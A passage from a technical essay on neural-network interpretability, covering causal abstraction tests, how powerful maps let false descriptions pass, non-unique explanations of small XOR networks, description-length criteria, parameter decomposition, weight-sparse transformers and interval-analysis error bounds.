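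Powerful maps can also remove apparent evidence of where a network performs a computation. In a second experiment, a small MLP received four vectors and decided whether the first pair and the last pair either both matched or both differed. With linear maps, the description that compares each pair separately scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would lead an analyst to conclude that the network had combined the two results by then. With a non-linear map, the score was close to perfect in every layer, so that evidence disappeared. Even in an untrained MLP, the most powerful map scored over 80 per cent.

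The maps that a search finds don't make every description pass. With every map tried, one description of this MLP, in which the first step copies the first vector and the second step does everything else, scored near 50 per cent on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues think φ was too small, because other experiments suggested that the activations do identify the first vector.

### A number and its reciprocal

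An error in a map can go undetected even when the map isn't a large neural network. For all positive numbers, a program that checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁ has the same outputs as the false description "x₀ > x₁". In *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues drew both numbers from 1 to 9 and tested this description by causal scrubbing, with 10,000 random replacements. It had a loss of zero, a perfect score.

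A commenter objected that scrubbing can distinguish procedures if the description has more steps. A description with a single step doesn't specify what happens inside it. Palumbo and colleagues show that extra steps don't help with this program. They give the description a separate node for each number and match its x₀ with the program's 1/x₀. Scrubbing may replace 1/x₀ only with its value from another input that has the same x₀, so 1/x₀ stays the same.

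Interchange interventions fail for a related reason. Suppose the base is (8, 5) and the source has x₀ = 2. After the swap, the description checks whether 2 > 5 and the program checks whether 1/2 < 1/5. Both return false. Moving 1/x₀ from one run to another always moves x₀ with it, because each determines the other. Both tests detect what information an activation carries, but not the form it takes.

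Tests can distinguish procedures that carry different information halfway through. Scheurer and colleagues tested a program that adds four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, using 24 descriptions with different orders. Swapping x₀ and x₁ didn't change the score, but descriptions that got more of the order wrong had higher losses. A description that starts with x₃ + x₂ fails because that sum can't be computed from x₀ + x₁.

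The four conditions can distinguish the reciprocal from the number if α and γ must be linear. The true description has 1/x as its intermediate value and needs no translation. A description that uses x instead passes only if α turns 1/x into x. The map α(r) = 3 − 2r does this for x = 1 and x = 2, but gives 2.5 for x = 4. A straight line meets the curve of x against 1/x at most twice. If x is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9, a linear α is therefore wrong for at least seven of the nine values, and the mismatch rate for that node is at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

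The equivalence conditions are essential here because the replaceability conditions alone can be met with the linear map γ(x) = 10 − x. If the program's two reciprocals form one component, the description replaces both at once. The map reverses the order of the numbers just as taking reciprocals does, so the program's last step gives the right answer for every pair, and both replaceability conditions have a mismatch rate of zero.

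If α is allowed to compute 1/r, the false description again passes all four conditions. Palumbo and colleagues remark that an analyst who prefers to keep complexity in the description would still choose the true one, but the four conditions don't include that preference.

### Thousands of descriptions of one network

Requiring a map to be simple doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network. They call this property identifiability, after a similar idea in statistics. They used networks small enough for a computer to list and test every candidate explanation.

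Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers with three neurons each. They searched it in two ways.

In the first search, they started with circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate by dividing its activations into 0 and 1, consistently with the gates feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

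The second search started with descriptions, in this case two algorithms for XOR, and tried mapping the intermediate values of each to different groups of neurons. Both algorithms had mappings with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. There were 159 such mappings in total, not counting those that a broader mapping included.

#### Two readings of the same neurons

The same activations can support conflicting interpretations, as an even simpler XOR network shows. Suppose two neurons, v and u, both hold x + y, and the rest of the network returns true if v + u = 2. In one description, v represents "x or y", with a cut-off at 0.5, and u represents "x and y", with a cut-off at 1.5. The output is true if "x or y" is true and "x and y" is false. Another description swaps what v and u represent.

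If the analyst treats the two neurons as one component, both descriptions satisfy all four conditions with no mismatches, and α only applies cut-offs. But the neurons are identical, so both descriptions are wrong to distinguish between them.

Interchange interventions on single neurons reveal this error. Moving the value of v from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) makes the sum 2 + 1 = 3, so the network returns false. If v meant "x or y", it would return true. A similar swap rules out the other description. But many explanations of Méloux and colleagues' network were consistent with every such swap, as the 159 perfect mappings show.

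#### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates, using two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size.

| Search | Median explanations, 2 neurons per layer | Median explanations, 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Descriptions first | 8 | 3,700 |

The first row is a lower bound because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to save time. The medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

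Training a network on several gates at once lowered the numbers, probably because it left fewer spare neurons, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They searched its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output of those layers.

The totals probably exaggerate the variety. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only in a connection that has no effect, and XOR has just four distinct inputs apart from noise, so a test has few chances to rule out a circuit. The finding that two different algorithms aligned perfectly with the same network is harder to dismiss than the large counts.

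Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should either state practical goals, such as predicting or controlling behaviour, and accept any explanation that meets them, or adopt stricter tests. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't settle which explanation to accept, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They acknowledge that large language models might not have this problem of competing explanations, but think that anyone who believes so has to show why.

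### Restricting the maps

#### Linear maps only

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search does. This rules out the reciprocal, which isn't linear. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score of linear maps also rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say it doesn't let them formally justify preferring linear maps.

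A linear map can still make a false description pass if the activations have many dimensions. In the prime-number example, the network stores a single number, and any linear map with a cut-off gets at least three of the ten numbers wrong. If the network instead stored the ten numbers as ten independent vectors, a linear α could label any four of them "prime", and the false description would pass again. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that these maps too had learned part of the task.

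Requiring a linear map can also rule out correct descriptions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store information non-linearly. Language models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle. A linear map can recover a day's two coordinates on that circle, but it can't convert them into the day's number from 1 to 7. Similarly, a description that refers to a wave's period (1 divided by its frequency) fails if the network stores the frequency. Most people would call that a difference of units rather than a mistake, but the rule that excludes the false description "x₀ > x₁" excludes this one too.

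A third problem is that a linear intervention may appear to control a variable that the network doesn't store in the subspace being changed. According to both Sutter and colleagues and Méloux and colleagues, Aleksandar Makelov and others showed that this can happen when swapping a linear subspace alters the network's output through pathways that are normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from how Makelov's team evaluated the method, and that whether they are errors depends on the definition of causality. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Luigi Gresele and Sebastian Weichwald repeated the point about causality in 2025.

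#### A penalty for complexity

Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing the shortest description that is faithful enough. An analyst could allow non-linear maps but add the length of α and γ to the description's length. The two false descriptions would then score poorly. The false description of the prime-number network contains the test twice, once in its first step and once in α, while the true description contains it once. The description "x₀ > x₁" needs a reciprocal in α to pass, whereas the true description takes reciprocals only in its own first step and needs no translation.

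It is hard to decide how heavily to penalise complexity in α. Suppose a linear α gives a mismatch rate of 5 per cent and a small neural network gives 1 per cent. The improvement may mean that the network under study stores the value non-linearly, or that α has calculated something the network didn't. The two mismatch rates can't distinguish between these explanations. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma: once non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers who train probes had the same argument for years and, in Sutter and colleagues' view, never resolved it.

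Reporting scores for maps of several sizes partly solves this problem. In the Pythia experiment, the eight-layer φ scored almost the same throughout training, so it revealed nothing about what the model had learned. The full set of scores showed that the map size needed for a perfect score fell as training went on. This trend is informative about the model, even if nobody can say which size is the right one to judge it by.

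#### Tests on new inputs

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on others. Sutter and colleagues' learned map φ scored perfectly on test sentences that the search hadn't used, but its accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that never appeared in training. The map evidently depended on the particular names.

Test inputs should differ in kind from those used to fit the map φ, and the analyst has to decide what kind of difference matters. If φ fails on new names, this is evidence against that map but not necessarily against the description, because another map might have extended to new names and supported it.

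Testing a description on new inputs does not detect a map α that calculates instead of memorising. An α that tests whether a number is prime will be right about 97 as well as 7, and α(r) = 1/r works for every positive number. In both cases, the description passes on any new inputs for which its outputs are right.

#### Control tasks

Researchers have also borrowed the control task from work on probes, where John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced it in 2019. The analyst trains the map on something arbitrary, such as randomly assigned labels. If the map does as well on those as on the real concept, its success with the concept is weak evidence that the activations encode it. Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts applied this idea to causal abstraction in 2024.

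An untrained network can also serve as a control, since it has learned nothing for the description to capture. With the non-linear φ, untrained Pythia models scored 100 per cent, so a high score in this test is not evidence that a model has learned the described computation. The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes information harder for φ to extract.

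If a map from activations to concepts fails a control, it is too powerful for its score to count as evidence for the description, though the description might still be true. A control with random labels measures how well a map memorises, so a map that calculates the concept itself can still pass. For example, a map that easily tests whether a number is prime might be unable to learn ten arbitrary labels.

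#### Accepting several descriptions

The remaining option is to stop requiring a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Wu and others argued similarly in their reply to Makelov, partly on the grounds that their method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate a network's behaviour.

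An analyst can reasonably accept both descriptions when they agree about everything the analyst intends to do. For example, descriptions in terms of frequency and period give the same predictions after conversion, so choosing between them is a matter of taste. But the two readings of v and u give different predictions about what happens when someone changes v alone, so an analyst who wants to edit that neuron can't accept both.

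Agreement also has to cover the inputs the network will receive. Scheurer and colleagues write in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* that an interpretation is only as reassuring as "the most malicious implementation compatible with it". For example, treating "x₀ > x₁" as interchangeable with the true description assumes that no input will be negative.

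## Choosing the components and the length of the description

Every test of a description's components depends on how the analyst divided the network. A coarser division of the 2-SAT network, for example, would have lowered both descriptions' overall mismatch rates without making them more accurate. An analyst therefore needs a reason to prefer one division to another. Researchers have mostly used the length of the description to choose, on the idea that the right components make a short description possible.

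### Why layers may be the wrong components

The number of layers a computation takes depends partly on how the network implements it. For example, a network can compute a fourth power by squaring a number in one layer and squaring the result in the next, or it can approximate the fourth power directly in a single wider layer. Gauderis and colleagues cite such alternatives, along with circuits that span several layers, as evidence that the basic units of computation are functional rather than architectural.

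Attention heads have the same problem. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer language model with six heads per layer. One head in layer 1 looks like a "previous-token head", a common type that attends mostly to the token just before the current one, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. Attention depends on how well a query from the current position matches a key from an earlier one. Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights that together produce this behaviour, and both pieces extend across several heads. Removing their joint contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had a substantial amount of it. Describing the heads one at a time would split this computation into fragments.

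A single layer can also do several jobs. Suppose a network judges which animal a picture shows and what colour it is. Let a be the evidence about the animal and c the evidence about the colour. The middle layer has two neurons, p = a + c and q = a − c, and the last layer computes p + q = 2a for the animal and p − q = 2c for the colour. The labels "animal evidence plus colour evidence" for p and "animal evidence minus colour evidence" for q are exact, so every mismatch rate is zero. But the labels don't show that the network does two unrelated jobs. Dividing the layer along the directions p + q and p − q instead gives one component for each job.

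A reader can do this algebra for two neurons, but if 512 neurons each mix 100 kinds of evidence, the exact labels contain 51,200 coefficients, and the reader is hardly better off than with the original weights.

### Wiring, functions and labels

Gauderis and colleagues express their theory in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine, but the central idea needs only a few maps. The first goes from the network's wiring to functions. Picture the network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, and write ⟦f⟧ for the function that box f computes. The map has to preserve structure, so for two boxes in a row,

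⟦f then g⟧ = ⟦g⟧ ∘ ⟦f⟧,

and two boxes side by side compute their functions in parallel. This is Montague's equation with networks in place of sentences.

Two further maps supply the explanation. One, I_S, labels the boxes in the wiring, and the other, I_C, labels functions according to their behaviour. The two must agree on every box:

I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧).

An analyst therefore can't give different labels to boxes that compute the same function. In the XOR network whose neurons v and u both hold x + y, the analyst can't label one "x or y" and the other "x and y". The condition also rules out labels that describe a box's purpose. If a program has one adder for prices and another for weights, both are labelled "adder", and only the wiring distinguishes them.

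Labelling every box "a mathematical function" still satisfies the agreement condition. To exclude this, Gauderis and colleagues require compositional faithfulness: someone who has only the labels must be able to rebuild each component. If R turns labels back into functions and d measures the distance between two functions, then

d(⟦f⟧, R(I_S(f))) ≤ ε

for every component f. Nobody can rebuild ReLU from the words "a mathematical function". The analyst chooses d, which might compare the functions only on activations from ordinary runs, or also on activations that interventions produce.

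#### Whether rebuilding the parts rebuilds the whole

Gauderis and colleagues write that reconstructing the components necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true at ε = 0, where it is the substitution principle, but it needs further assumptions at any larger ε.

Suppose the first of two components copies x and the second multiplies it by 1,000. If the rebuilt first component returns x + 0.01 and the second is exact, each component is within 0.01 of the original, but the final output is off by 10.

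The claim therefore needs a limit on the components' sensitivities, as the earlier bound on accumulated error did. The distance d must also cover the slightly altered activations that the rebuilt components pass to each other.

### Matching the description's components to the network's

Gauderis and colleagues use a definition that builds on *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI) by Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024). In that paper, an abstract interpretation labels a model's wiring, for example by marking a certain wire as carrying brightness. A concrete interpretation also labels the values, so that 0 on this wire means dark and 1 means bright. Either can be partial. A transformer's wiring diagram has few labels inside because its attention heads have no meaning in advance. Tull and colleagues mainly recommend models whose parts have meanings from the start, such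 as causal models, whereas Gauderis and colleagues look for meaningful parts in a network that already exists.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, examine how the components of a description relate to those of the model it describes. Causal abstraction usually compares the results of interventions on the two models. Their stronger notion, component-level abstraction, also pairs each component c of the description with a section c′ of the network's wiring. For every possible input s to that section,

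τ(c′(s)) = c(τ(s)),

where τ translates the network's values into the description's. This is component equivalence with no mismatches, and it has to hold for all values rather than for most inputs in a distribution. In the strict version no translation is necessary, and c and c′ compute the same function.

An abstraction provably extends to the component level only if the analyst has grouped the network's variables suitably. Each description variable Y is represented by a group of network variables. In deterministic models such as neural networks, if the analyst traces the wiring backwards from Y's group and stops at the groups for Y's direct causes, the trace must not reach any other variable's group.

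Suppose a network receives x and y, makes a copy y′ = x that nothing else uses, and outputs x + y. An analyst describes it as "Z = X + Y" but groups y′ with y and defines τ so that it doesn't depend on y′. The description correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on X and Y. But it treats Y as independent of X, even though the group for Y includes y′, which is copied from x. No part of the network computes that group without using x, so the description's Y has no counterpart in the network. One of Lorenz and Tull's counterexamples fails for the same reason. In the x + y network, leaving y′ out of the group solves the problem, so the grouping caused it, not the formula.

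Lorenz and Tull also show that these abstractions can be defined without mentioning interventions. If every component matches and the wiring condition holds, the two models agree under all interventions on the description's variables. This is a strong argument for testing component by component, but it covers only exact matches. Lorenz and Tull leave open how many abstractions of practical interest meet the condition.

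### Length and error in bits

Even among divisions that allow an accurate description, some give much longer descriptions than others. Gauderis and colleagues compare them using minimum description length, a principle from statistics. The cost of communicating what a network does is

L(behaviour) = L(description) + L(behaviour | description),

where L counts bits and the last term is the correction, the extra information that someone with the description needs to recover the network's behaviour exactly. Statisticians usually minimise the sum, because their data contain noise that a model shouldn't reproduce. An analyst of a network knows its function exactly, so Gauderis and colleagues keep the terms apart. They set a cap on the error and look for the shortest description under it.

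For example, suppose a network receives a whole number from 0 to 1,023 and answers yes or no. It says yes from 512 upwards, except that it gives the opposite answer for eight scattered numbers. Stating the threshold rule takes 20 bits in some fixed code. Naming an exception takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ignoring the few bits that mark where a list ends, three descriptions compare as follows:

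| Description | Length | Correction | Total | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 20 bits | 80 bits | 100 bits | 0.8% |
| Threshold rule with eight exceptions | 100 bits | 0 | 100 bits | 0 |
| Lookup table | 1,024 bits | 0 | 1,024 bits | 0 |

The total is the same for the first two descriptions, because exceptions take the same number of bits wherever they appear, but the analyst can use the cap to choose between them. At 1 per cent, the bare rule is the shortest acceptable description. At 0.5 per cent, which allows five errors, the analyst has to add three exceptions, for 50 bits. At zero, all eight are necessary. The lookup table becomes the shortest exact description only if the rule has more than 100 exceptions, and an efficient code for lists would raise that number.

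Now suppose the exceptions are exactly the numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 128, and that stating this takes another 20 bits. An exact description then needs 40 bits instead of 100, and it is also the shortest description allowed under the 0.5 per cent cap. But the bare rule is still the shortest under the 1 per cent cap, so an analyst using that cap would miss the network's second rule.

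#### The cost of dividing a network

For a network with many components, the length of a description also depends on the division. Gauderis and colleagues add up three costs:

L = L(wiring) + Σ_f L(⟦f⟧) + L(labels).

They call the first two together representation complexity. The third, interpretation complexity, is the length of the description needed to relate the components' functions to concepts a person has. The sum of all three is an upper bound on the explanation's shortest length, because anyone with the wiring, the functions and the labelling method could derive the explanation.

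A linear classifier illustrates representation complexity. It turns 64 input features into two scores for animals and two for colours. Describing it takes 8 bits for each number in the weights and 16 bits for each box or wire.

| Division | Boxes and wires | Numbers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate animal and colour parts, with a connection between them | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
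| The same parts without the connection | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The connection carries hidden values from the animal part to the colour part, which doesn't use them. Removing it shortens the description by 80 bits and allows what Tull and colleagues call a no-influence argument. Without the connection, no path leads from the animal part's 32 features to the colour scores, so changing those features can't affect the scores, whatever the weights are. The diagram with the connection doesn't support that conclusion, even though both diagrams compute the same function.

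The constants can change which description is shorter, though Gauderis and colleagues say their exact values matter less than that comparison. If each box or wire takes 75 bits or more to describe, the description of the undivided classifier is the shortest of the three. The constants matter less in large networks, where a typical box contains thousands of numbers.

The example also has a shorter solution that they don't list. After the cut, the animal part consists of two consecutive linear maps containing 136 numbers. Multiplying them gives a single map with 64 numbers and lowers the total to 1,136 bits. The function is the same, but the description no longer includes the four hidden values that the network computes between the two maps. So if the cap applies only to the final output, minimising length can remove real steps from the description. A cap on each original component prevents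 this, but the analyst must then keep those components, which may be badly chosen.

Gauderis and colleagues arrange existing methods by how they handle this trade-off:

| Method | What must match the original network | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Describing attention heads as they are | Nothing, since the network keeps its own division | Computations that cross heads or share one |
| Replacing layers one at a time with transcoders | Each component, within ε | Patterns that span several components |
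| Attribution graphs from replacements that span layers | The whole network's output, within ε | Where in the original a step takes place |
| Training a new network with mostly zero weights | Nothing | How any existing network works |

### Whether shorter means easier to understand

A shorter division can have components that are harder to explain. Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion says when a new division M′ is still an improvement on M. If L_rep is representation complexity and L_int is interpretation complexity, the condition is

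L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M).

New components must shorten the description of the wiring and functions by at least as many bits as they add to the labels. Cutting the classifier's connection saves 80 bits, so the description would get longer overall if explaining the new components took 100 bits more. This criterion follows from the definition of total length, but it compares two upper bounds, and lowering an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the shortest explanation gets shorter.

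In practice, nobody can measure the right-hand side. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives the shortest encodings to forms people tend to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks divisions exactly as people would, every reduction in length also satisfies the criterion. But choosing such a code requires knowing what people find easy, which is the same quantity that was hard to measure.

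This approach relies on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which says roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The argument is that a network succeeds by exploiting regularities in its task, and people's concepts often describe the same regularities. Compression keeps regularities and discards the rest, so what remains should be intelligible. The networks for modular addition support this to some extent. They use a compact method based on trigonometry that people already knew, although researchers had to work hard to recognise it.

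Other examples suggest that shorter descriptions aren't generally easier to understand. A compressed file is shorter than the text it encodes, but people can't read it. A simple random-number generator repeatedly multiplies by one constant, adds another and takes a remainder. Its description fits on a line, yet a person can't tell from reading it what the thousandth output will be. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power. They also stress that their theorems don't depend on the conjecture, but without it the theorems give no reason to expect that people will be able to follow the shortest accurate description of a network.

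### Dividing the weights instead of the layers

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find components without relying on layers or heads. It writes the network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, each of which matters on only some inputs. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the pieces must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each piece should be as simple as possible.

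*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents an earlier version of the method and derives its training objective from description length. With C components, naming one that is active on an input takes log₂(C) bits, and stating how strongly it contributes takes a fixed number of additional bits. This fixed number controls how fine the decomposition is. If it is zero, all the components merge back into the original network.

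Bushnaq and colleagues applied a newer version to their four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. By the formula above, naming those 205 takes about 2,700 bits per position.

The description also has to include the pieces themselves. A rank-one piece of this model's attention weights contains 1,536 numbers, and one from an MLP contains 3,840. Together, the pieces in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they replace. A description of the whole network may therefore be no shorter than the network, even though the description for a single input is much shorter.

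The description also loses accuracy. The original model's loss is 2.71. With all the pieces present, the loss is 2.72, but with only those that matter at each position, it rises to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training.

#### Excluding lookup tables

A set of pieces could match the network on every input without explaining how it works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine giving each training input its own piece, which produces the right output for that input, and adding one more piece so that the sum equals the original weights. Only one piece is active on each input, so the description of what the network does on that input is very short, but the full set of pieces is a lookup table.

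To exclude such cases, they require the output to stay the same whichever of the supposedly irrelevant pieces are present. The lookup table fails this test because adding another input's piece makes the answer wrong. The requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of pieces accounts for input x₁ and another for x₂, the two sets together should give the right output for both.

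Training can't cover every combination, so an optimiser searches for harmful ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, which suggests that this approach works. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available, as one would expect if they were splitting general features into narrower ones.

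But a longer search finds combinations that break the description. The KL divergence from the original model's output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation to 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since an adversary can combine many tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one. They don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the network.

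They also point out that a short list of weights isn't the same as a short account of a computation. The list shows which pieces matter on an input, but not what function they compute together once their outputs pass through the network's nonlinear steps.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a network whose own components are easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it, replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages. When a sparse model and an ordinary one had the same overall loss, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections.

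One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another records whether the mark is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The 32 that are not part of the circuit presumably serve other behaviours, which this description leaves out.

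A second circuit led to a correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs. The model determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text so far. If that account is right, a longer list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that it did, in the complete model as well as the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. A description that only matched outputs on familiar lists would have given no reason to expect these mistakes.

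These networks take a lot of compute to train and run, and they perform worse than ordinary networks of the same size. Gao and colleagues had not scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They treat circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. They spent about a day of manual work on each of the three circuits they studied closely.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested even smaller components, individual MLP weights, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule was good, this should recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, while restoring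 the weight everywhere else should recover at most 25 per cent. A good rule also had to apply to at most half of all positions, which excludes "always".

| Model | Weights with a good rule on the text used to write it | Weights whose rule reliably held on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
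| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. Sparse training helps, and the difference between the columns shows how many short rules fit only the text they were derived from. But in the best model, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights have no short rule that reliably holds, and neither do about three-quarters of the weights with the largest effects. These rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Some of the weights without such a rule may matter in situations too varied for a short rule to cover. Others may do something intelligible only in combination, in which case a single weight is too small a component to describe.

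## Error bounds that hold for every input

Many of the short rules for single weights failed on new text. Program analysts usually want a guarantee for all inputs, so their descriptions give a range of answers that always contains the right one, rather than a single answer that is almost always right.

### Agreeing with a network and enclosing it

On whole numbers from −4 to 4, the absolute-value network with the faulty ReLU in its first branch matches the description "absolute value" except at 4. The description "a number from 0 to 4" is correct for every input, but it doesn't specify the output for any particular input.

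Abstract interpretation makes the second kind of description precise. Let f be a component and f♯ the description's version of it, which takes a set of possible values and returns another set. The description is sound if

f(S) ⊆ f♯(S)

for every set S that it can express, where f(S) contains all the outputs of f on members of S. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, apply this definition to networks and point out that sound steps compose. If one step encloses the first component and another encloses the second, running them in order encloses both components together. Mismatch rates can add up over a hundred components, but a hundred sound steps are still sound.

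The maps α and γ have to fit together for this to work. If the description uses intervals, α sends a set of numbers to the smallest interval around it, and γ sends an interval to the set of all numbers inside it. For any set S and interval I,

α(S) is contained in I exactly when S ⊆ γ(I).

A pair of maps with this property is a Galois connection. Taking I to be α(S) gives S ⊆ γ(α(S)), so translating a set into the description and back may add values but never removes any. For example, the set {−3, 2} becomes the interval [−3, 2], which translates back to every number in that interval. The pair also determines the tightest sound version of any component f, which maps an interval I to α(f(γ(I))), the smallest interval containing all of f's outputs on I.

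Palumbo and colleagues' γ returns a single activation, so translating an activation into a symbol and back may not recover the original. Their conditions allow descriptions that name a specific value at each step but are wrong on a small share of inputs. A sound description must be correct on every input, though it may be vague on all of them.

### How intervals lose precision

Interval analysis runs a network on intervals instead of numbers, using simple rules. For example, if one number lies between a and b and another lies between c and d, their sum lies between a + c and b + d. The table shows these rules applied to ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1.

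| Value | Computed interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(−x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

Every rule is as tight as possible, but the last interval is too wide because interval analysis treats the two ReLU outputs as independent, although both depend on the same x. Their sum reaches 2 only if both ReLUs return 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) give a shorter example in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For x between 0 and 1, interval analysis puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always zero.

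Splitting the input range solves the problem here. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is zero and the sum lies between 0 and 1. The sum has the same range for x between 0 and 1, so combining the two halves gives the exact range. In a larger network, each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative may need its own split, and n such ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

### What interval analysis can certify

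The computed range depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. Baader and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. For these inputs, interval analysis gives an output range of 0 to 1.5 for one network and exactly 0 to 1 for the other. Replacing a component with an equivalent one therefore preserves the semantics but can change what an analyst can prove.

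The method computes very accurate ranges for some networks. Baader and colleagues prove that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and every margin δ above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function and has computed ranges within δ of the true ones for every box of inputs in the region.

The margin matters because, according to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), interval analysis can be exact on every range only for piecewise linear functions of one variable that never change direction. The absolute value falls and then rises, so no rewriting of its network makes the computed range exact for every input range. The margin also matters for classification. Mirman and colleagues show that, for any ReLU network that classifies three particular points on a line, interval analysis fails to prove some true statement about the regions around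 them. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, since an approximation with a margin can still fail close to a boundary between classes.

The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points two units apart with alternating labels, where the goal is to prove that the label stays the same within a distance α of each point. They show that such a proof is impossible for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. If α is 0.5, it is impossible for nine points, although networks with one hidden layer can classify all those regions correctly.

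These theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that with rounding, no margin is necessary. For any target function, rounded to the numbers a computer can store, there is a network whose computed range has exactly the same endpoints as the rounded function's range on every box of inputs between −1 and 1. Finite precision helps because the network has to match the function on only finitely many inputs.

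Such networks exist, but they aren't necessarily easy to train. Hwang and colleagues report that ordinary networks classify over 99 per cent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while the best provably robust networks stay below 63 per cent. An analyst describing an existing network also can't replace it with one that is easier to analyse.

### Tighter enclosures and current tools

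More precise methods track how values depend on each other. For x between −1 and 1, the output y of a ReLU satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which together describe a triangle. In the absolute-value network, the upper limits for the two ReLUs are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. These add up to 1, so the triangle bounds give the true range.

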